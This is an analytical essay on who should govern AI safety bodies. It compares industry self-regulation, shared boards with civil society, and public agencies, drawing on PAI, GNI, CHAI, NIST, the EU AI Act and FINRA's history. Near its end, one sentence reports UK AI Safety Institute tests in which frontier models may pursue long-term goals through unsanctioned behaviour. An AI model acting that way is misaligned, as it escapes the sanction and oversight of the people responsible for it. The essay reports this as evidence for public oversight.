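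Their practical defence is that they first wanted federal oversight and did not get it. If the alternative is a public body at some unknown date, a private one can at least start hiring testers, training auditors and finding out which tests work. Congress could later give its standards legal force, but legislators would then be starting from a text that the companies had written, and might find it hard to depart from. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more sceptical still, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions to respond to public worry without solving the underlying problem.

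### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. Meta and Nvidia signed even though Zuckerberg and Huang had spoken out against new rules, perhaps because its terms were much less demanding than those of the stalled executive order might have been.

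The accord's signatories accepted four safeguards: technical controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by their own boards. Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* describes the agreement as voluntary, with room for federal legislation later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

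The Accord set no dates, so the administration's AI task force agreed on dates with the companies on 3 December. The task force's chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, knows the FINRA model well because he used to chair the SEC. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments.

| Deadline | What each company will do | Who does the work |
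|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form a team to monitor model safety | The company's employees |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A firm or organisation that the company chooses |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls | The company |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The company |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Independent members of the company's own board |

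Each company therefore writes its own minimum standards. Its auditor checks the company's work, and a committee of the company's own board judges whether it has complied. None of the five commitments requires the task force to approve the standards or read the audits. Six companies may well set six different minimums, and an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met its standard even if that standard was far too low.

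The order of the deadlines makes this worse. The companies must hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The Standards Authority is also unlikely to have certified any auditors by the time the companies must choose them, even if it meets the timetable it hopes for.

"Independent" means something different here than in Hassabis's plan. An independent director of a company usually has no significant ties to its management, but still owes loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Such a director may be willing to stop a reckless chief executive from ruining the business. A director of a self-regulator has to consider harm to people who are not shareholders, including harm that would cost the company nothing.

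The Accord does have some value as a source of pressure. The White House published the deadlines, so journalists can ask on 1 January which companies have hired an auditor. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has also told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The threat is fairly believable because the administration froze Anthropic's models in June. But the administration would be acting at its own discretion, whereas the companies had hoped a self-regulator would give them predictable rules.

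### A separate standard-setter

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a variant in which an independent organisation sets the standards and auditors check whether companies meet them. Hassabis would give both jobs mainly to one body.

Company accounts in the United States work in much the same way. A private organisation, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules, and every listed company hires an accounting firm to confirm that it has followed them. An AI body that only wrote standards would have some advantages over the Hassabis plan. It would need far less computing power and fewer highly paid engineers, so it could manage with less of the industry's money. It would also have fewer chances to favour an individual company, because it would never decide whether that company's model had passed.

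Gadinis's variant would also improve on the Accord, since auditors would all apply the same standard and the companies would not write it. But the auditors would still need access to the models and have a reason to please their clients. In accounting, for example, Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts, and Congress responded by creating another body to inspect the auditors of listed companies. A standard-setter with auditors thus tends to need a regulator as well, so it is not obviously simpler than a FINRA for AI.

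Congress may be heading in that direction. Hashim and colleagues report that two of the three current bills would rely on independent verification organisations to check frontier models and create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to supervise those organisations. This would restore the public supervisor that the companies' plan lost in September, but none of the three bills has passed.

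Even a strong supervisor and a truly independent majority would not answer Austin's complaint in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) that a few executives and officials are making these choices "without any form of political accountability". An expert director with no ties to Google or OpenAI is free to vote against those companies, but the people their models might harm did not choose that director and cannot remove one who ignores them.

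## The case for sharing the board with civil society and academics

A multi-stakeholder body shares board seats or votes among companies, charities, universities and sometimes governments, to try to give the people AI may harm some say over its safety rules. Supporters think people who bear the risks should have votes as well as a chance to be heard. For example, if a facial recognition system leads police to the wrong person, the developer may lose a customer, but the person arrested may spend a night in a cell.

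Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, helped establish the Partnership on AI (PAI). In the MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI*, he recalls wanting "a deep sense of a democratic process", with a balance between civil society, industry, academia and philanthropy. He adds that consulting civil society early can catch problems such as discrimination before developers build them into a system.

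There is good reason to listen to civil society, but an advisory board could serve that purpose. The case for giving it votes also depends on the claim that companies will ignore advice when it is expensive to follow. A director with a vote can refuse to approve a weak rule. If the companies later want to loosen a strict rule, they need their critics' votes again. Supporters also expect legislators and the public to trust a rule more if the industry's critics have approved it.

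However, the public does not elect civil society directors either, and cannot vote them out. These directors can speak for people whom the companies overlook, but a digital rights group picks its own leaders and answers to its own funders, and two such groups may disagree about what the public needs.

### How the Partnership on AI shares its board

The Partnership on AI (PAI) began in 2016 with six company seats, held by Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and, in alternate years, Google and DeepMind. It recruited six non-profit directors to match them. PAI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* later set out a plan to grow to 18 directors over three years. For-profit companies and "public benefit" organisations, which include universities and public bodies, would each hold nine seats, so neither side could outvote the other.

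The same amendments opened the company seats to businesses other than the founders. This may matter more than the extra seats, because a bank that buys AI tools could well want stricter testing than the developer that sells them. One of the board's current vice-chairs comes from Capital One.

A nominations committee helps the board find new directors. When the bylaws changed, the committee's chair was Carol Rose, who ran the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The Partnership on AI (PAI) explains that the board must also approve each organisation that applies to become a partner, so the current directors have a large say in who joins the board and who joins PAI.

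Each partner company makes an annual charitable contribution. It cannot tie this gift to a particular project, but it can stop giving.

The directors stay out of the findings of individual projects, so companies cannot rewrite a report they dislike and non-profit directors cannot insist on a tougher one. When the Partnership on AI announced its new chair in 2026, it called the board "a body of trusted advisors". Half the seats on such a board give non-profits much less influence than half the seats on a board that decides whether a model may go on sale.

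The steering committees of the Partnership on AI (PAI) have even less power. Its European Steering Committee, the first for a particular region, advises on strategy, programmes and partnerships. Members can press for a topic, but PAI's board approves the strategy. The committee's topics include the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, auditing, and the monitoring of AI agents. Of the 18 inaugural members PAI lists, seven work for large businesses, including Amazon, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Others come from critics and research groups such as the Future of Life Institute and Chatham House.

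### Why Access Now left

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from PAI in October 2020 after about a year. At the time, non-profit, civic and human rights groups already made up over half of PAI's more than 100 members, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*, and the bylaws divided the board equally.

Access Now described "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" within the Partnership on AI (PAI). It had not seen PAI change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a complete ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and concluded that PAI's publications could never match that position.

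It was probably right about the last point. The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all PAI members, had led or supported bans on facial recognition, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known vendors of the technology. PAI had published an educational guide to facial recognition without saying whether anyone should use it. A body that seeks consensus among these members will struggle to endorse a ban, however it divides its board seats.

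PAI's executive director, Terah Lyons, replied that changing an industry takes time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. Lyons said that companies had already made some "incremental choices" because of PAI, and pointed to Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a deepfake detection challenge. On facial recognition, PAI had judged that it could do more good by informing the debate than by taking a side. This is a fair defence of a young organisation, but Lyons would not name the companies involved in PAI's work on fairness and transparency, so outsiders could not check how much those companies had changed.

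An evenly divided board evidently does not guarantee that awkward topics reach the agenda. VentureBeat asked Lyons about the power of big technology companies a week after a US House subcommittee had concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were monopolies. All four were among PAI's original backers. Lyons said that PAI had produced no research and formed no steering committee on AI's role in concentrating that power, although it had a project on sharing AI's economic gains.

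Since then, PAI has amended its bylaws and grown to about 140 partners. In 2026 Jatin Aythora of the BBC succeeded an Apple executive as chair. PAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists two directors as new that year, Christina Colclough of the Why Not Lab and Helen King of Google DeepMind. These changes make the board more varied, but Access Now's main complaint was about what companies did after the meetings, and the changes do not oblige companies to act on what they hear.

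### Separate constituencies at the Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) works on free expression and privacy in the technology industry. It is not an AI safety body, but it has gone further than PAI in giving each group power of its own. Under its *Governance Charter*, companies, non-governmental organisations (NGOs), academics and investors each form a constituency that chooses its own directors. An independent chair has the thirteenth vote on the board.

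The most important decisions need two-thirds of the full board and at least half of each constituency. If every seat is filled and nobody has to step aside, the rule works out like this:

| Group | Seats | Votes needed in favour | Votes that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| NGOs | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Academics | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Investors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent chair | 1 | No separate requirement | Cannot block alone |
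| Whole board | 13 | 9 | 5 |

Neither the companies nor the NGOs can rewrite GNI's principles without the other's agreement, and the lone investor can block either group. The same approval threshold applies to hiring or removing the executive director, changing the assessment process and expelling a member.

A simple majority of the full board can approve the budget, admit members and accredit the assessors who check whether companies follow GNI's principles. The six company directors would need only one or two allies to accredit an assessor whom all three NGO directors distrusted. Constituency voting therefore protects the principles better than it protects the choice of assessors.

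An assessor examines each company in the Global Network Initiative (GNI) every two to three years. The company chooses the assessor from GNI's accredited list and negotiates the fee. The assessor reviews the company's procedures and some specific cases, then writes a report. The company may correct factual errors and suggest redactions before anyone on GNI's board sees the report, according to GNI's *Assessment FAQ*.

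Until recently the board alone judged the result. *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* (Aung, 2025) describes a new process in which a task force of GNI members makes an initial judgement, and the board then reviews the same documents and makes the final one. This lets NGOs without a board seat take part. Both groups judge whether the company is making a "good faith effort" to follow the principles and is improving over time. A company can pass that test while still doing real damage, so it would be a poor way to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

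GNI's assessment process is also slow. The first three companies in the current cycle were assessed in the second half of 2024. GNI planned to publish the outcomes in its annual reports for 2025 and 2026, and the first report appeared in November 2026 (Anjum, 2026, *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report*). AI developers replace their best models several times in that time.

GNI's board needs a two-thirds majority, including half of each constituency, to find a company compliant. It needs the same majority to place a company on "special review", GNI's formal status for a company that has fallen short. Because two NGO directors can block a finding of compliance and four company directors can block special review, a company could end up neither cleared nor punished.

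Two well-known members left GNI over problems that no voting rule would have fixed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had spent two years helping to negotiate GNI's principles and had been a member since its launch in 2008. It withdrew in 2013, after leaks about National Security Agency surveillance showed that the US government had secretly interfered with companies' security and barred them from discussing it. EFF no longer believed that audits, "no matter how independent", would reveal such interference, and it would not sign joint statements without knowing what the companies were hiding.

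New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, an academic member of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), left in 2016. In *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, Labowitz and Posner (2016) wrote that GNI lacked the staff, money, governance structures and shared vision it needed. They wanted a "credible and transparent system" for evaluating companies and thought it premature to agree terms for admitting a group of telecoms companies. They also thought the board was not willing enough to deal with these problems. GNI has since changed its assessments, but companies still choose and pay their assessors.

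### The Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US non-profit that develops guidance on medical AI, is an example of a body with a broad membership but no formula for sharing power. Four of the seven voting directors on its first board came from the Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford and Johns Hopkins (Coalition for Health AI, 2024). The other three were a venture capitalist, the head of a digital medicine society and Horvitz of Microsoft. Two federal health officials sat on the board without votes.

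CHAI also set up four advisory boards, for health systems, patients and communities, industry, and start-ups. A Google executive and the head of the digital medicine society co-chaired the patient board. The venture capitalist chaired the start-up board, and Horvitz and a second Google executive co-chaired the industry board. Google had no vote on the governing board, but its executives co-chaired two of the advisory boards. No patients' organisation had a voting seat on the governing board or chaired the patient board.

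Critics focused on large technology companies. The venture capital firm a16z argued that incumbents such as Google, Microsoft and Mayo would control which products reached the market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. In June 2024 Republican lawmakers objected that small businesses had no guaranteed place in CHAI's governance. The two federal officials left the board the following month.

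The second Trump administration went further in October 2025, when Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, said CHAI could become a "cartel" that start-ups would have to join to compete, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* reports. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, answered that its 3,000 members included start-ups and smaller healthcare providers, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won’t Squeeze Out The Startups*.

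Both sides were partly right. Big technology companies held only one of the board's seven votes, so its make-up does not support the charge that they ran CHAI. Membership of CHAI did not give a company a vote, but the companies had more influence in the working groups. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* counted about 15 of these groups, led by researchers from companies such as Amazon, Intel, Oracle and Microsoft.

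CHAI's experience also weakens the claim that a mixed body earns trust. One administration saw its mixed membership as a reason to work with it and lent it two officials, whom the next administration cited as proof of bias.

CHAI's main project, a planned national network of about 30 laboratories to test medical AI before hospitals bought it, had collapsed by then. Anderson now calls the project a misstep and says that hospitals cared more about monitoring tools already in use. CHAI has since turned to guidance and partnerships, and Anderson says that it is not a gatekeeper. It released governance playbooks in May 2026 and then formed a group to help healthcare organisations defend themselves against powerful models, as *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (Hughes, 2026) reported in August. The abandoned laboratories might have provided some of the missing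 evidence that medical AI works. In December Anderson was discussing whether state-run trials could supply it, according to *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026).

### The cost of a seat and the threat to leave

A large developer can assign policy staff to a safety body as part of their jobs, while a small charity has to take somebody off other work. GNI expects its directors to attend at least three board meetings a year and to be active in its events and projects, and it may expel a member that stays away for more than twelve months. NGOs pay only nominal dues, but they still have to find the staff time. Civil society groups face the same difficulty on standards committees, where drafting can take years.

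Defenders of shared boards would pay civil society and academic directors for their time. The money could come from a common pool that every company pays into, with rates fixed in advance, so that no company could cut off a director who had just voted against it. Payment would bring in groups that could not otherwise afford to take part. It would also make the industry's critics partly dependent on its money, and a group that needed the fee might hesitate to resign the way Access Now did.

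A company that dislikes a vote can also leave GNI. Under GNI's charter, the board is to fit its work to "the level of company participation and available funding", so each departure could reduce the work GNI does.

CHAI lost two founding companies, Microsoft and Amazon, and Horvitz stepped down from its board. Fierce Healthcare connects these losses to the administration's attack. But *Breaking News* (2025), a blog post written when Amazon had let its membership lapse and Microsoft was reviewing its own, notes that neither company had said there was a connection. There is no report that either had lost a vote. At PAI and GNI, the members that resigned in protest were civil society groups and academics. Companies may have had little reason to do the same, because PAI avoided the position on facial recognition that would have hurt them most and GNI's rules let them block a penalty.

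Defenders of constituency vetoes reply that a company has less reason to leave if the others cannot outvote it, and that civil society gets the same protection. But a veto favours whatever happens if the board does not act. If a board needed the support of half of each constituency to declare a model unsafe, the companies could block the finding and the developer could release the model. If it needed the same support to declare the model safe, two NGO directors out of three could block its release.

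The second rule would give civil society real power over a release, so it is the rule companies would be least likely to accept voluntarily. They could refuse to join, or leave after the first model failed. PAI and GNI carried on after some of their critics resigned, but a body that lost the largest developers would have few dangerous models left to test.

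## The case for public bodies that companies advise but do not govern

People who favour public bodies point out that a developer can leave the Partnership on AI but must follow the law of any country where it sells its models. They want officials to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and companies to supply evidence and advice. The officials would answer to an elected government, which voters can replace, and to the courts, which can overturn unlawful decisions.

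Developers' staff may well be the best people to estimate how much a model would help someone make a weapon, but they have no special knowledge of how much of that danger strangers should bear in exchange for better software. Neither do independent directors or the heads of charities. On this view, only a government has the right to impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it.

Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes requiring a government licence for every frontier model. Independent auditors would check each model against standards that a neutral technical agency, such as NIST, would set after consulting companies, academics and civil society. A submitted audit would count as approved if the government did not act within a set time, much as merging companies in the United States can usually complete their deal once the waiting period ends. This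 would protect developers from endless delay, but an understaffed agency would end up approving models it had not reviewed in time.

### Steele's argument from finance

Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, is now a fellow at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, accepts that a self-regulator could have a narrow role within a wider system of public rules. He worries that the United States will lock in an arrangement that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

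Wilkins (2026), the institute's president, warns in *Fear Itself* that companies can use "safety" to protect themselves from competition, and wants workers and civil society to take part in public oversight. The institute is also wary of independent boards that leave the owners in charge. For that reason, Roosevelt Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026) dismisses the "independent editorial board" promised to CNN in a media merger.

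The 2008 financial crisis partly supports Steele, but it also shows that putting officials in charge is not enough. From 2004 the SEC supervised the largest American investment banks under a programme the banks had chosen to join. Bear Stearns had to be rescued in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers failed that September. The SEC's chairman then closed the programme, concluding that "voluntary regulation does not work". No bank sat on the SEC, but the banks' freedom to leave had weakened their supervisor from the start. CAISI is in a similar position when it tests models for the government under agreements that developers were free to refuse.

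Finance has since moved some way towards Steele's view, in a shift that began long before 2008. Congress widened the SEC's power over self-regulators in 1975. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the agency as going "from holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room". Even Cato thinks part of this shift was justified, because self-regulators can fine companies and shut them out of a market.

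FINRA, which Hassabis took as a model, is therefore much more public than the word "self-regulation" suggests. Steele and the supporters of an AI version might disagree about little if it had that much supervision from its first day, but they disagree sharply about starting with a private body and adding the supervisor later. The White House Accord postpones public control in the same way. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

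### The consortium at NIST

The closest American example of companies advising without governing is a consortium of more than 200 organisations that the Commerce Department launched in February 2024. Its purpose was to support the AI Safety Institute, which the department had recently created inside NIST. According to FedScoop's *Commerce launches AI safety consortium with more than 200 stakeholders*, the consortium would help write guidelines on testing models' capabilities, attacking models to find their weaknesses, and watermarking AI-generated content. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the institute could not work "in a bubble separate from industry".

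The members ranged from OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon to the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation. NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives* collects statements from the oil company BP, the Cleveland Clinic, California's technology department, a children's mental health company and METR, among many others.

Each member signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract that lets a federal laboratory and an outside organisation pool staff, equipment and results. The laboratory may not pay its partner under such a contract, so NIST received a great deal of expertise without paying members for it. Members joined working groups on risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. NIST decided what to publish. The consortium had no governing board, so members such as OpenAI and the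 AFL-CIO could not vote down a guideline.

After the change of president in 2025, NIST used the same control to change the consortium's purpose. In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent members a new agreement that removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and added a reference to reducing "ideological bias". In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI. The consortium continues without "safety" in its name, and its task groups now help NIST with work such as the testing standard.

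NIST's members could only sign the new agreement or leave, whereas members of a trade association could have voted on a change like this. The organisations that cared most about fairness had no formal chance to object when the programme dropped it from its aims. The change can be defended as democratic, since a new president with different priorities had won an election, but very few voters can have had an opinion about the wording of a research contract.

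### The EU AI Act's three organs

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, creates three advisory bodies to assist national authorities and the European Commission, the EU's executive.

| Organ | Members | Rules on interests | Powers | Progress by September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Board | One representative of each member state, whom that state appoints for three years, renewable once | Must work objectively and impartially; companies have no seats | Coordinates national authorities; gives opinions and recommendations | Had met for a year |
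| Scientific panel | Independent experts whom the Commission selects | Independence from every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models; public declarations of interests | Advises on general-purpose models, helps evaluate them and sends alerts | Commission still taking applications for 60 places |
| Advisory forum | Companies, civil society and academics whom the Commission appoints for two years, up to a maximum of four, plus five permanent institutional members | Balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and between small and large companies | Gives opinions when the AI Board or the Commission asks for them | Not yet formed |

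All three organs mostly advise, including the AI Board, which is not a governing board despite its name. The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, and national authorities enforce most of the rest. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

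The scientific panel can prompt an investigation without waiting to be asked for its opinion. It does this by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert", which must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel may send one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the Act's test for "systemic risk" and so should face stricter rules. For example, it could send an alert if its experts suspected that a model already on sale gives real help to people planning attacks on power grids.

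After informing the AI Board, the Commission may demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can appoint panel members to do the evaluation. If the danger is serious, it can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The developer has no vote at any stage. But the Commission does not have to act on an alert, so officials who wanted to avoid a quarrel with a large company or its home government could ignore it.

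The panel's strict independence rule covers ties to any provider of AI systems, a category that now includes a large share of the software industry as well as the frontier developers. The forum's rule is looser because the forum exists to hear from interested parties. Its permanent members include three European standards organisations, whose drafting committees rely heavily on company experts.

The EU handled the timing less well. Developers' duties under the Act's chapter on general-purpose models began in August 2025, before the Commission had chosen the experts who were supposed to warn it about those models.

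### The UN panel and the Oxford alternative

The United Nations also has a scientific panel, but it has no power over companies. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to write a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The panel is not allowed to tell governments which policies to adopt.

Anyone can apply to join. The Secretary-General proposes 40 people, considering their expertise, region and gender, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve as individuals. No more than two may share a nationality or employer, and UN staff are ineligible. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the first 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

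The UN requires members to declare financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their judgement, but company employees can still serve. This brings in people with inside knowledge of frontier models. However, readers have to judge for themselves whether a member's employer influenced a finding, which is difficult when 40 people sign one report.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), an Oxford group's response to an early draft of the UN's plan, proposed a more distant role for companies. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would be responsible for the main report, although former employees could apply. Companies would have their own advisory council, with seats for large developers, small firms and businesses that use AI, and civil society would have a separate one. Each council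 would meet at least three times a year and comment on the draft report.

Separate councils have an advantage over the mixed boards of the Partnership on AI or the Global Network Initiative because civil society groups would not have to bargain with companies over a joint position. The experts would hear each side's view without compromise. Either council could add a footnote to the report only if its members agreed unanimously. The industry council would probably not do so often, because its members would include rival developers and their customers.

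Companies would have had more influence in the working groups below the committee. Morse and colleagues proposed four groups of 15 to 20 experts, and up to three in each could have ties to industry or civil society. The groups would decide by consensus, so one company scientist could hold up a report that everyone else supported, unless the group followed the proposal's advice to include every credible position and moved on.

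Governments would have had the most influence. A council of 40 member states would approve the experts and the final report, whose wording it could change by a two-thirds vote. If all 40 voted, 27 governments could soften a finding that the scientists thought correct. Morse and colleagues accept this because governments are more likely to use a report they have approved. This is a reasonable trade-off for a body that only informs people, but it would be alarming for one that decided whether a dangerous model could go on sale.

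### Balance and openness in US law

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to most groups of outsiders that the president or an agency sets up, or uses, to obtain collective advice. Each committee's membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents. The agency has to file a charter, announce meetings in advance, open most of them to the public and release the committee's papers. A federal official approves the agenda and attends every meeting. The committee normally expires after two years unless the government renews it.

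These rules would address several complaints about AI safety bodies. Reporters could watch the companies argue for a weaker test, and a committee of six developers would look badly unbalanced. But judges have disagreed about whether they can enforce the balance requirement, because the Act does not specify which viewpoints a committee must balance.

Agencies can also stay outside the Act fairly easily. The Act covers collective advice, so an agency can argue that it does not apply to a research consortium like NIST's, whose members have contracted to do technical work. An agency can also meet companies and ask each for its own opinion, as long as they do not agree on a common recommendation. And the Act exempts task forces made up entirely of federal officials.

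That last exemption is broader than it sounds. In 2001 a group under Vice President Dick Cheney drew up a national energy policy, and campaigners suspected that energy executives had helped to write it. They sued for the group's records, arguing that the executives had in effect been members. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled against the campaigners, holding that an outsider counts as a member only if they can vote on the group's decisions or veto them.

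Taking away a company's vote can also take away the public's right to see what the company said, which is a problem for the view that companies should advise but not govern. If only officials have votes on the administration's AI task force, for example, its talks with the six signatories of the Accord can stay private, and it need not invite anyone who disagrees with them. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force, and the Director's office can also exempt its own advisory committees from such requirements on national security grounds. Supporters of public bodies therefore need a disclosure rule that covers meetings with companies, whether or not the companies have a vote.

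### Staff, access and political control

Critics doubt that governments can oversee AI companies effectively. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, the knowledge gap between companies and regulators is wider in AI than in finance and is likely to grow. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the main risks or judging developers' safeguards.

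Pay and speed are both part of the problem. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that an industry-funded self-regulator could offer market wages, which civil service rules forbid public agencies from doing. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) points out that federal rulemaking is slower than frontier AI development. Even a well-staffed agency would have nothing to test if developers withheld their models.

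The political objection is harder to answer. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) warns against a regulator under White House control, and recent events lend the warning some support. NIST rewrote its consortium's aims within weeks of a new administration taking office. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including its AI board. The administration froze Anthropic's model without a published test, and a president with that power can also release a model without one, perhaps because the developer is a friend.

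Congress has traditionally protected regulators from this by giving commissioners fixed terms and limiting the president's power to fire them. That protection now looks weak. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several such agencies while their lawsuits continued.

Defenders of public bodies have good answers to concerns about staff and access. Congress already lets the SEC and the federal banking regulators pay more than the ordinary civil service scale. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks, but no banker sits on a board above it, so industry can fund a regulator without governing it. A legislature can also require companies to give access, as the AI Act does. Frazier's own evidence of danger includes tests in which the UK's AI Safety Institute found that frontier models may pursue long-term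 goals through unsanctioned behaviour, so at least one government has hired people who can identify such risks.

This capacity takes time to build, so it makes sense to start before an emergency. LawAI, a legal research institute, proposes a strategy it calls "radical optionality", in which governments aggressively adopt measures that make AI safer without hindering innovation much, so that they can still make good decisions about far more powerful systems later. Hiring testers and securing access to models seem to fit this strategy, since neither commits a government to banning anything.

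A compromise is to let officials set the goals and private specialists work out the methods. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose making AI companies buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so the idea has some support inside the industry. It would reduce the number of experts a government had to employ. But companies would have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator, and the government would still need enough experts of its own to notice when they did.

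Defenders of public bodies have no equally good answer to the objection about political control. They can say that an agency has to work within a statute and give reasons that a court can examine, while a private body can often change its position without saying so publicly. They can also point out that the objection applies to the rival plan for a FINRA-style body under the SEC, because a president who replaces the SEC's commissioners gains influence over every body the SEC supervises. A president would find it harder to take over a purely private body, but developers could also withdraw from it.

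## Does it matter who holds the board seats?

Plans for AI safety bodies usually say how many directors should come from companies and how many from outside. How much those numbers matter depends on the voting rules and on who chooses the outside directors. Suppose a board has five directors who work for frontier developers and six who are independent, and it is voting on whether to block the release of a model that helped testers plan a cyberattack. All six independent directors want to block it, and all five company directors are opposed, perhaps because their own next models would face the same test.

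If a simple majority of votes cast is enough, the board blocks the model's release by six votes to five. Any one of the following changes would allow the release.

| Change | Votes to block | Votes against | Why the model goes on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all directors must agree | 6 | 5 | Blocking now takes eight votes |
| Seven directors must be present, and the company directors stay away | None | None | The board cannot hold a vote |
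| One independent director is ill | 5 | 5 | A tied motion fails |
| The companies nominate the independents, and one nominee takes their side | 5 | 6 | The companies have a majority |
| "Independent" means only "not a current employee", and one independent is a retired executive who still owns shares in a developer | 5 | 6 | The companies have a majority |

These results assume that a developer may release a model unless the board objects. If the developer needed the board's approval instead, the changes in the first three rows would block the release, because the companies would not have enough votes to approve it. With the last two changes, the model would be released under either system. A founder with limited bargaining power should therefore probably fight harder over nominations and definitions than over the exact voting threshold.

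A quorum of six would let the independents meet without the companies, but only if all six attended. Some boards let the chair break a tie, so the choice of chair can matter as much as who holds a seat. Public governors hold the majority on FINRA's board, but its chair is an industry governor, the chief operating officer of the broker Raymond James, according to FINRA (2026).

A majority of one is also fragile because it needs every independent director on every vote. If each of the six sides with the companies on one vote in ten, regardless of what the others do, the chance that all six vote together is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. If a seventh independent replaced one of the company directors, the independents could lose one vote and still have a majority, and the chance of that majority holding would rise to about 85%. These figures are simplified, since company directors sometimes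 vote against each other and a case that makes one independent waver will often make others waver too, but a spare vote would still help a lot.

### The scandal at FINRA's predecessor

FINRA's public majority originated in the 1990s, when its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), both regulated brokers and owned the Nasdaq stock market. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. Dealers known as market makers bought shares at one quoted price, sold them at a higher one, and kept the difference.

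In August 1996 the SEC reported that market makers widely avoided quoting many shares in odd eighths. They would quote $20¼ or $20½, for example, but not $20⅜. This made the smallest gap between their buying and selling prices a quarter of a dollar instead of an eighth, so an investor who bought 1,000 shares and later sold them could lose an extra $125 to the market makers. Some market makers harassed or refused to trade with competitors who offered better prices.

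NASD knew of facts pointing to this practice by 1990 but did not investigate it properly. It was also lax about making dealers honour their quoted prices and report their trades on time. The SEC attributed these failures partly to market makers' undue influence over NASD's regulation and disciplinary work. NASD's members seem to have captured it even though it had legal powers over them and a federal supervisor.

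NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings. It accepted a censure and 14 undertakings, and committed to spend $100 million over about five years on better surveillance and more staff. It also moved regulation into a separate subsidiary and gave people from outside the industry a majority on its main board. NASD changed so much at once that it is hard to say how much of any later improvement came from the board seats.

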